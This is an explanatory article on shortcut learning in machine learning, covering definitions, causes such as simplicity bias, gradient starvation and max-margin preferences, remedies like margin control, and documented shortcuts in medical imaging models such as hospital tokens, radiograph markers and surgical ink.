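# Shortcut learning, and whether conflicting objectives remove it

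## What is a shortcut feature?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning model bases its predictions on a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. The model does well while the pattern holds but fails when it doesn't. Researchers have found the problem in image recognition, language processing, robotics and medicine, and call it by several names, including spurious correlation and dataset bias. Whether a second, conflicting training objective can remove it depends first on what counts as a shortcut and how to tell whether a model uses one.

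Much of the later literature cites Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. Software had labeled each X-ray as pneumonia or no pneumonia, based on the radiologist's written report. Training adjusts the network until it can predict the label from features of the image, meaning patterns among its pixels. On new X-rays from the same two hospitals (an internal test), the network reached an AUC of 0.931. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On X-rays from Indiana University (an external test), the AUC was 0.815. Indiana supplied only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the confidence interval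 is wide (0.745 to 0.885), but even its upper end is below the internal result.

The network scored higher on the internal test, which pooled radiographs from both hospitals, than on Mount Sinai's radiographs alone (0.805) or the NIH's alone (0.733). This is probably because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's radiographs carried the pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH's. In the pooled data, about 91% of the positive images therefore came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negative ones from the NIH. Knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients within a single hospital, but on the pooled data a rule that ranks patients by hospital alone scored 0.861.

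Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. Heatmaps showed it responding to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The heatmaps came from this network, although later accounts often say that the pneumonia classifier used the token. The token was not necessary, since most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

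In this example, the hospital's marks are a *shortcut feature*, an input pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in the settings where the model will be used. The signs of disease in the lungs are a *core feature*, whose relation to the label holds across those settings. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, picks the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), where ℓ measures the error on input xᵢ with label yᵢ. It does not distinguish between shortcut and core features, because using either can lower the average loss.

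Average accuracy can also hide where the errors fall. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Label and background together define four groups. A waterbird on land is an *exception*, a training example on which the shortcut points to the wrong label. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images are in that group. Standard training gave 97.3% average accuracy at test time, but 60.0% on the group where the model did worst. Accuracy on the worst group is called *worst-group accuracy*, and it has become the usual measure of shortcut learning when the groups are recorded.

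### Nested sets of decision rules

The most widely used definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which treats every trained model as a decision rule from inputs to outputs. The paper sorts the possible rules into nested sets. The largest set contains all rules, including useless ones. The next contains the rules that fit the training data, and a smaller set within it contains those that also pass an internal test, on fresh examples from the same distribution. The smallest set contains the intended solution, which also passes external tests, on examples from different distributions. A shortcut is a rule that passes the internal test but fails the external ones.

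In one toy example, a small network learns to sort pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features are enough to solve this task: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and location. The network learned to use location. When the experimenters moved the objects to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance.

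No test on images from the training distribution could have exposed this. If two rules give the same answer on every image that the distribution can produce, they get the same score on any sample from it, however large.

Relying on an imperfect shortcut can raise a network's internal test score, which makes the test misleading. Zech and colleagues drew cohorts of 20,000 patients that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the external score fell to 0.641. Someone choosing between the two networks by internal score would have picked the one that did worse at Indiana.

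Splitting an internal test into groups partly solves the problem, as Waterbirds shows, but only if the data contain exceptions and someone has already thought to record the background. The stars and moons data contain no exceptions, so this method can't be used there.

### Predictivity and availability

If both features predict the label, the label alone can't determine which one a model uses. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity* from its *availability*. Predictivity is how often the feature agrees with the label. For a feature z whose sign indicates one of two classes, y = −1 or y = +1, it is the probability ρ = Pr(y = sign(z)). Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input.

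To vary the two independently, they generated artificial data. Each example starts from two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. The distance between the class averages of each number determines its predictivity. The procedure then multiplies each number by a scale factor α, spreads it along a random direction in a 100-dimensional input and adds the results: x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more prominent in the input without making it more informative about the label. Passing a feature through layers of a random nonlinear network makes it less prominent. In pictures, size acts like α, which may be why models so readily rely on a background that fills the frame rather than on a small bird.

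In this scheme, the shortcut is by definition the more available and less predictive feature. Hermann and colleagues found that, given enough amplification, networks could prefer the shortcut to a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also reports that shortcuts are less predictive and more available, but it measures availability differently, using a mathematical approximation of network training.

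Some shortcuts don't fit the pattern. In the stars-and-moons data, location and shape both predict the label perfectly, and location becomes less predictive only when the setting changes.

### Noise, memorised examples and fragile features

A noise feature has no systematic relation to the label, even in training, so relying on it does not help a model on new examples. Relying on a shortcut can help on an internal test, because the shortcut does carry information about the label.

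Shortcut learning also differs from memorisation. A model that memorises individual training examples gets those right but fails on new ones from the same source, which an internal test detects. Zech and colleagues stress that their result was not this kind of overfitting, because they took every score from held-out images. But the two faults can occur together. In the Waterbirds experiment, the network classified all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but its worst-group accuracy on new images was 60.0%. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, that very large models may memorise the examples that lack the shortcut instead of learning the relevant features. A model can therefore classify all of these examples correctly in training and still rely on the shortcut.

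Adversarially fragile features are patterns that a tiny, often invisible change to the input can flip, changing the model's answer. Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning, because the changes act on patterns that predict the label in the dataset. But a feature is fragile if a small change to one input can flip it, whereas it is a shortcut if its correlation with the label fails in another setting. A metal token is large and visible, and it would still be a shortcut even if no small change could disguise it. An attacker can also plant a shortcut by adding training images that carry a coloured patch and a false label. Steinmann and colleagues count such backdoor triggers as shortcuts introduced by a manipulated sampling process.

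### Where the definitions disagree

Machine learning researchers use the term "spurious correlation" loosely. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) classified 287 papers by what researchers found wrong with such a correlation. In 126 papers the problem was that it does not generalise, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it is harmful, and in 53 that a human would not use it. A paper could be in more than one category. Only 12 papers used the causal sense that is standard in statistics.

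These senses differ in practice. Steinmann and colleagues define spuriousness relative to a task: someone specifies the relevant features, and any correlation between another feature and the target is spurious. A shortcut occurs when a model uses such a correlation. Some of these correlations are *sampling-induced*, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on pictures of waterbirds. Others are *world-induced*. Waterbirds live near water, so even a representative sample would show the correlation, and the background is spurious only because the task is to judge the bird. If the task were to classify by habitat, the bird's shape would be the spurious feature. Steinmann and colleagues therefore object to the formal definition in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which requires that the spurious attribute not be predictive of the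 label. They argue that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, and that a correlation's strength should not determine whether it is. They accept the essence of Geirhos and colleagues' account but find it too coarse to relate the field's different terms to one another.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines spurious features by conditional independence. A feature is spurious if it adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none in deployment. This definition allows for correlations that exist in the world without appealing to relevance. For example, water can still accompany waterbirds in deployment, as long as it adds no information about the label once the bird itself is known.

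The hard cases are patterns that hold nearly everywhere. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A classifier that relies on the tube might pass a test at many hospitals and then miss untreated patients in the emergency department. The tube is a shortcut from the start by the standard of task relevance, but it becomes one by the standard of external testing only when a test includes untreated patients. An advantage of the external standard is that an experiment can check it, but it means little until someone says which settings the model is for.

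*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) defines a shortcut by comparing two features within one model, without referring to new settings. For example, a model might classify pictures of red or green digits, where the true label depends on the digit and the suspected shortcut is the colour. S_colour is measured on pairs of pictures that differ in colour but share a digit class. It is the rate at which the model gives both pictures the same answer, minus the rate at which they truly share a label. S_digit is the same difference for pairs that share a colour but differ in digit class. Colour is a shortcut relative to digit if S_colour < S_digit, and the size of the bias is (S_digit − S_colour)/2. A model that uses only colour gives different answers for every pair of the first kind, so S_colour is 0 − 1 = −1. It gives the same answer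 for every pair of the second kind, so S_digit is 1 − 0 = 1 and the bias is 1. A model that uses only the digit scores zero on both and has no bias.

The definition is exact and ensures that a core feature is never a shortcut, but it is also very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists and the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, there is a shortcut relative to that core feature. The model's own output, treated as a two-valued feature, is usually such a shortcut. Ordinary mistakes therefore count as shortcuts even if no pattern in the training data caused them.

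### The disagreement test

Most of these definitions lead to the same kind of experiment. The experimenter builds examples on which the shortcut and the core feature point to different answers, and checks which one the model follows. Geirhos and colleagues describe an image with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran the same kind of test in 1907 on Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, and found that the horse answered correctly only when it could see a questioner who knew the answer.

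In a recent example from robotics, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained control models that receive camera images and a written instruction. The training data contained two tasks, each filmed from a different angle, so the camera angle alone identified the task. At test time the experimenters swapped the angles. They measured the success rate and a *shortcut rate*, the share of episodes in which the robot attempted the task that matched the camera angle instead of the one in the instruction. They needed both measures because a robot can also fail by fumbling the right object, and the success rate doesn't distinguish the two failures. Although the shortcut feature was available to both models trained on this data, SmolVLA never followed the camera angle, while a variant built on a different vision-language model was highly prone to do so.

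Models can also rely on a shortcut to different degrees. Hermann and colleagues spaced 900 probe points evenly over all combinations of z_s and z_c and measured how closely a model's answers tracked the sign of each. They then subtracted the score of the statistically optimal classifier for the training data. That classifier also uses the shortcut to some extent when the two features are correlated, so only the excess counts as *shortcut bias*.

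The test needs examples with a clear right answer, so it can't use inputs such as pure static. It also needs a particular feature that someone suspects is a shortcut. Zech and colleagues found that a network could perfectly separate Mount Sinai's inpatient radiographs from its emergency ones. They learned why only after going through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

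## Why do models learn shortcuts when better features are available?

A disagreement test can show that a model follows a shortcut, but not why the model learned it. The reason depends on whether the shortcut provides information that the core feature lacks.

### When the loss rewards the shortcut

Coloured MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits in which the task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are wrong at random, so a model that identifies every digit correctly is right only 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and the colour agrees with the label for 90% of the images in one part of the training data and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test data. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) report that standard training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images but 23.7% on the test images. On greyscale copies, test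 accuracy was 73.0%.

The most accurate classifier for this training distribution uses colour, because colour carries information about the label that the digit doesn't. More data from the same distribution or a better optimiser would only bring the model closer to that classifier. Getting a different one requires changing the data or the objective.

### When the core feature is enough

In many tasks, the core feature alone determines the label. In Waterbirds, for example, the label depends only on the bird, so a network could reach zero training loss using the bird alone, and the same classifier would work on any background. Standard training still produces networks that rely on the background.

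Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reproduced the problem with a linear model. One coordinate of each input was the label itself, y = ±1. Another was a shortcut ten times as large, which agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples. The other 298 coordinates were random noise. After 50,000 passes over 1,000 examples, the model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%. It scored about 90% on the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% on the rest.

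The loss was almost zero, so the optimiser had not got stuck. It had found another way to get every training example right, even though one coordinate of the input contained the answer.

### Simple features come first

One proposed cause is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. Researchers had often used this bias to explain why large networks generalise well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. One piece is enough if all the positive examples lie to the right of zero and all the negative ones to the left, but the boundary needs four if the two classes alternate in five bands along the line (a "5-slab").

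They built datasets with one linear feature and many slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which broke its link to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, the level of guessing. Shuffling all the slab features together did not change the AUC, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy on the same number of examples when the linear feature was removed.

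The same thing happened with images. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero for cars and a one for trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

Shah and colleagues then weakened the simple feature so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, while each 7-slab feature still predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone, and their test accuracy was about 95%. Simplicity bias can therefore lower accuracy even on an internal test. Averaging several independently trained networks or training on adversarially altered inputs didn't help, because the resulting models still used none of the 7-slab features.

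In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested which features networks learn when several predict the label equally well. In the training images for their procedure, WCST-ML (named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test), properties such as colour, shape and size varied together, so any of them was enough to predict the label. In the test images they varied separately, which showed which property a network had learned to use. On drawings of simple objects, three different architectures all relied on colour, with accuracy near 100% when colour defined the right answer. On photographs of faces the preference was weaker, but the networks used ethnicity more than gender and gender more than age.

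Many settings of a network's parameters fit the training data. Scimeca and colleagues found that the settings that use colour take up a far larger volume of parameter space than those that use a less favoured feature, and that the loss tends to be flatter around the colour settings. In their explanation, a search from a random starting point is therefore more likely to end at a colour solution. They attribute the difference in volume to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a function. According to earlier theory, functions with short descriptions are exponentially more common in parameter space, and the researchers' estimates of each feature's complexity correlated with the networks' preferences.

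Shortcut bias depends on the architecture as well as the feature. Hermann and colleagues trained networks of different depths on the same data and found that the bias increased with depth. It was also larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones. For very wide two-layer networks, and under some simplifying assumptions, they proved that networks with ReLUs (units that output zero for any negative input) are biased towards available features and linear networks are not.

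They also tested availability in pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours encoded the shortcut and the core feature. A standard image network, ResNet-18, relied more on the circle as the circle got larger. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied on the circle even if the square was more predictive.

These results explain why a network learns a shortcut first. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes early training and doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later. It also can't explain their simulation, where the shortcut and the core feature are both linear and so equally simple.

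### Gradient starvation

The loss function is one reason the core feature may never catch up with the shortcut. With two classes, labelled y = ±1, the *margin* on an example is m = y·f(x), where f(x) is the model's output. The margin is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence in the right answer. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is then log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Its slope has size 1/(1 + eᵐ), which determines how much the example contributes to the next update. The slope is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067, about 75 times smaller, at a margin of 5.

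Suppose the model learns the shortcut first and reaches a margin of 5 on the ordinary examples. Those examples also contain the core feature, but they now contribute almost nothing to the updates, so little pushes the model to learn that feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation* in an analysis of how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

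Pezeshki and colleagues formalized the idea in a model where each feature i has a strength sᵢ in the data and the trained network has a response zᵢ* to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 weakens the trained network's response to feature 2, or dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) when feature 1 is stronger and the two features are weakly coupled. The proof covers two-class classification with networks wide enough to behave like linear models during training.

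The proposed remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the outputs, (λ/2)·‖f‖². Large margins now raise the loss, so the shortcut can't grow so strong that ordinary examples stop contributing to the gradient. On Coloured MNIST, this raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%.

The network still used colour. On blank images that contained only a colour, it scored 9.4%, the same as the standard network. But it was much less confident on those images, so when a digit was present, the digit's shape could outweigh the colour. Every method in this comparison used the test environment to choose its settings, so the result shows that the penalty can control which features a network uses, but not that someone unaware of the shortcut could find the right penalty.

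### The XOR theorem

Pezeshki and colleagues treat the network as nearly linear in their proof. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network without that simplification. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label, y = −x₁x₂, is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers. It is positive when they differ, and neither number predicts it alone. The third number is the shortcut, which agrees with the label on a fraction 1 − λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

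The proof follows training through three stages:

1. Within a very short time, each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's weight in the output.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR signal also grow, but they get a push at each step that is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this stage the network's answer is simply x₃ on nearly all inputs.
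3. The ordinary examples now have large margins, which slows the growth of the shortcut. The same margins suppress the growth of the signal exponentially, and this stage takes up most of the training.

At the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions as d increases, even though the network has processed at least roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. The network cannot memorise the exceptions because each batch consists of fresh examples, so suppression by the shortcut is enough to produce the failure.

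The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so exceptions become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. The outcome can differ when the share of exceptions is fixed. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with d = 100 and a large enough λ, the shortcut weights grew, overshot and then shrank, and several units learned the XOR signal at around step 500. The network eventually classified the exceptions correctly too, but the shortcut survived in a separate set of units.

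A simplified version with a single unit indicates how long this might take. Once the shortcut has settled, the signal grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of examples that are exceptions. The rate is 0.40 when λ is 10% and 0.09 when it is 1%, so learning the signal takes more than four times as long at 1%.

Li and colleagues saw a similar order on Coloured MNIST, where the network learned colour quickly and the digit became dominant only later. Smaller training batches reduced the shortcut bias. This fits their theory, which predicts that updates computed on the full dataset favour the shortcut, while the noisier updates from small batches favour the core feature. The theory assumes squared loss and a network that has already split into a shortcut part and a core part. LaBonte and Muthukumar found such a split in simulations, but only when exceptions were fairly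 common.

### The margin preference and the exceptions

Longer training does not always replace a shortcut with the core feature. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model for 50,000 passes, and it still relied on the shortcut. They trace this failure to the solution that cross-entropy approaches in the long run. When a linear model can separate the classes, many weight vectors will do so. Gradient descent on cross-entropy converges to the direction of the shortest one that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. This is called the *max-margin* solution, and its definition does not favour core features over shortcuts.

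In a small constructed example, the core feature equals y, and the shortcut equals 10y on ordinary examples and −10y on k exceptions. Each exception also has a private coordinate of size 10 that is zero for every other example. This coordinate could stand for a scratch that appears on only one photograph.

Let a be the weight on the core feature and b the weight on the shortcut, and write s = 10b for the shortcut's contribution to the margin on an ordinary example. By symmetry, every private coordinate gets a weight of the same size, c, with the sign that helps its own example. The margins must satisfy

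- a + s ≥ 1 on ordinary examples, and
- a − s + 10c ≥ 1 on exceptions.

The shortest weight vector meets both conditions exactly, so a = 1 − s and c = s/5. Its squared length is then

a² + b² + kc² = (1 − s)² + s²/100 + ks²/25.

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = 100/(101 + 4k).

Any scratch unique to a new exception never appeared in training, so its private coordinate has no weight. The exception's margin is therefore a − s = 1 − 2s, and the model classifies it correctly only if the shortcut supplies less than half of the ordinary margin, which requires 4k > 99.

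| Exceptions in training (k) | Shortcut's share | Core feature's share | Margin on a new exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.98 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.29 | −0.42 |
| 24 | 0.508 | 0.492 | −0.015 |
| 25 | 0.498 | 0.502 | +0.005 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.60 |

With 24 exceptions in the training data, the model gets every new exception wrong, and with 25 it gets every one right. Training accuracy is 100% in both cases.

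The model learns the shortcut because doing so lets it fit the training data with smaller weights, measured by the squared length of the weight vector. Using the core feature alone requires a squared length of 1. The shortcut is ten times larger, so it needs a tenth of the weight, which contributes only 0.01. Memorising each exception adds 0.04, so with 10 exceptions the total is 0.41, still less than for the core feature alone. The best mixture of the two has a squared length of 0.29.

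Without the private coordinates, the model can't memorise anything. The conditions become a + s ≥ 1 and a − s ≥ 1, and the shortest solution is a = 1 and s = 0, so a single exception eliminates the shortcut completely. With private coordinates, the shortcut survives because the model can memorise the exceptions. Larger coordinates make memorising easier, so it takes more exceptions to overcome the shortcut. The model needs one exception in training to get new ones right when the coordinates have size 1, and 100 when they have size 20.

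The number of ordinary examples doesn't appear in the formula, so 24 exceptions don't remove the shortcut whether they are among a hundred examples or a million. Repeating an example or giving the exceptions more weight in the loss adds no new condition on the model's weights, so reweighting leads to the same max-margin solution, as Puli and colleagues note.

Real data have no private coordinates, but a model can use random noise to memorise examples instead. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin model in their simulation depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise coordinates. In the proof, they add up the noise patterns of the exceptions and use the total as weights. This raises the margin on each exception in proportion to the number of coordinates d, but changes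 the margin on other examples only in proportion to √d. The model can therefore memorise the exceptions with relatively little effect on the other examples. The result holds even when the model has fewer parameters than there are training examples.

This may also explain why Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly unbiased while Puli and colleagues found a strongly biased one. Hermann's inputs were built from only the two features, so a linear model had nothing else it could use to memorise examples.

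*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) observed on image data that the weights needed to fit a set of examples grow with the size of the set. A model that uses the shortcut and fits the few exceptions therefore needs much smaller weights than one that fits every example without the shortcut. The paper proved that when this gap is large enough, the max-margin classifier must use the shortcut. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that enlarging a model well beyond the point where it fits all its training data can improve average accuracy while reducing accuracy on minority groups. The paper attributes this to a bias towards solutions that memorise fewer examples, which favours the shortcut because a model that uses it has to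 memorise only the exceptions.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) argues that when a model combines a shortcut with memorised exceptions, its training loss reaches zero too early, and it stops learning before it finds more meaningful patterns. The paper adds that memorisation can be essential for generalising on some data.

### Margin control

A model that uses only a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin, whereas a model that relies on the shortcut tends to have larger margins on ordinary examples than on exceptions. Puli and colleagues therefore designed losses that decrease until the margin reaches a chosen level and then increase, an approach they called *margin control*. Spectral decoupling is one of the four versions they tested. They prove that, in their linear setting with fewer coordinates than examples, a model with equal margins on all training examples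 must depend only on the core feature.

They compared these losses with standard training and with two methods that train one model, use its behaviour to identify likely exceptions, and then train a second model. Just Train Twice gives the likely exceptions more weight. Correct-n-Contrast trains the network to represent examples of the same class similarly. The datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA (celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut) and CivilComments (online comments, with toxicity as the label and mentions of demographic groups as the shortcut). The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs. The experimenters used group labels in the validation data to choose settings for the first three columns, but not for the last three.

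| Method | CelebA, groups known | Waterbirds, groups known | CivilComments, groups known | CelebA, unknown | Waterbirds, unknown | CivilComments, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 | 71.7 | 69.9 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| Margin control (range of four losses) | 79.4–82.8 | 75.9–80.5 | 67.8–69.9 | 70.3–76.7 | 74.5–78.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

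Every margin-control loss beat standard training in every column. Their advantage over the two-stage methods is clearest when the groups are unlabelled, as is usual when the shortcut is unknown. But each method was run only twice, and even the best one got about one in six examples wrong in the worst group.

The size of the improvement also depends on how carefully experimenters tune standard training. On CelebA, Pezeshki and colleagues reported 40.4% worst-group accuracy with standard training and 83.2% with spectral decoupling. Puli and colleagues got 72.8% with standard training after tuning the learning rate and weight decay, and found that different combinations of the two could change the result by more than 20 points. They suggest that large values of both imitate margin control by stopping margins from growing.

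Equal margins don't guarantee that a model has dropped the shortcut. In the exceptions example, the max-margin solution already gives every training example a margin of exactly 1, so a loss that only evens out the margins wouldn't change that solution. The proof for margin control doesn't apply there, because the ordinary examples are copies of one another and several equal-margin solutions exist. Networks with more parameters than examples also have several such solutions, as Puli and colleagues acknowledge. They rely on weight decay to choose among them, and the evidence that this works comes from the experiments in the table.

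### Where shortcuts form in a network

If a shortcut were confined to a few layers, retraining those layers might remove it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts are confined in this way in four image architectures, each divided into six blocks. They trained pairs of networks side by side, with some blocks learning from clean data and others from data that contained a shortcut. The shortcuts were a handwritten digit in the corner of a photograph (in a strong and a weak version), the background in Waterbirds, and gender in CelebA. They then measured how many of the extra errors on clean test images depended on each block. The strong digit, for example, raised the error rate of VGG-11, an older architecture, from 7.2% to 52.4%.

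The early and middle blocks mostly determined how strongly the network encoded the shortcut, but no single block accounted for the whole effect, and the most important blocks varied with the data. In a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding of the strong digit. For gender in CelebA, the fifth block accounted for about 60% in all four architectures.

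The loss of core features was concentrated in the final layer. When only that layer learned from clean data and every earlier block learned from data with the shortcut, between 67% and 88% of the extra errors disappeared. Much of the core information must therefore have survived in the earlier blocks, and the final layer had failed to use it. This is a milder failure than the one in the XOR theorem, where the network barely learns the signal. The difference may be because these networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and probably had useful features for recognising birds and faces before they were trained on data with the shortcut.

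## What shortcuts have been found in medical and text models?

Researchers planted most of the shortcuts in the experiments above, but the ones in hospital archives and text collections got there by accident, and nobody recorded where they were. To find them, researchers test a model on data from another source, change one suspected feature, or remove the part of the input that should matter and see how accurate the model still is.

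### Hospital marks, ink and age

Zech and colleagues tested a network that detects pneumonia in X-rays. In each test they set the threshold to catch 95% of cases, because a screening service would want to miss very few. On pooled images from the NIH and Mount Sinai, the network correctly cleared 70.6% of those without pneumonia. On images from one hospital at a time, it cleared 45.1% at Mount Sinai, 23.4% at the NIH and 23.0% at Indiana. The pooled result depended partly on a shortcut, telling the two hospitals apart, and was much better than any single hospital would have seen.

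Training on images from only one hospital removes that shortcut, but each network still scored lower at the other hospital. The network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 at the NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, while the one trained on Mount Sinai images had 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at the NIH. Neither did significantly worse at Indiana than at the hospital it was trained on.

Shortcuts within a hospital may explain part of the drop in scores at other hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from inpatient wards were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. But the hospitals also labelled their images differently. Mount Sinai's software counted a report as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. So a lower score at another hospital is a reason to look for a shortcut, but it doesn't prove there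 is one.

A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. They had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network on data combined in the same way. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH. The network did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

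They tested two other explanations for the drop. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the network's size was not the cause. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so different definitions of "positive" did not cause it either.

Heatmaps highlighted regions outside the lungs, including the markers that show left and right on an X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, an increase that multiplies the odds by about a million. At most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

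Collecting the data more carefully did not solve the problem. The researchers trained a second set of networks on positive and negative images from the same Spanish region, and these also did much worse on outside data. Some shortcuts, like the chest tubes described earlier, could also work on outside data, so an external test would not reveal them. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and either might still be correlated with the disease there. When the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the researchers' department, the Allen School (2021), warned that such shortcuts could lead to diagnostic errors in clinics.

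Medical treatment can also leave marks that models use as shortcuts. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents shortcut-detection software, lists chest tubes as a documented case. In dermatology the mark is ink, because surgeons often outline a suspicious mole before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested a commercial melanoma classifier on 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas. Without ink, the classifier detected 95.7% of the melanomas and correctly classified 84.1% of the harmless moles as benign. With ink, it detected all the melanomas but classified only 45.8% of the harmless moles as benign. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the images, that figure rose to 97.2%. The lesions were the same throughout, so differences between patients can't explain the result.

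The shortcut can also be a trait of the patient. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) studied 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure and found that networks could predict sex from a chest X-ray with an AUC of 0.96 and age with an AUC of at least 0.90. They then selected training data in which patients aged 63 or over were much more likely to have heart failure. A network trained on these data to diagnose heart failure had an AUC of 0.66 on test patients without that skew. When a trait correlated perfectly with the diagnosis, the network often predicted the trait instead.

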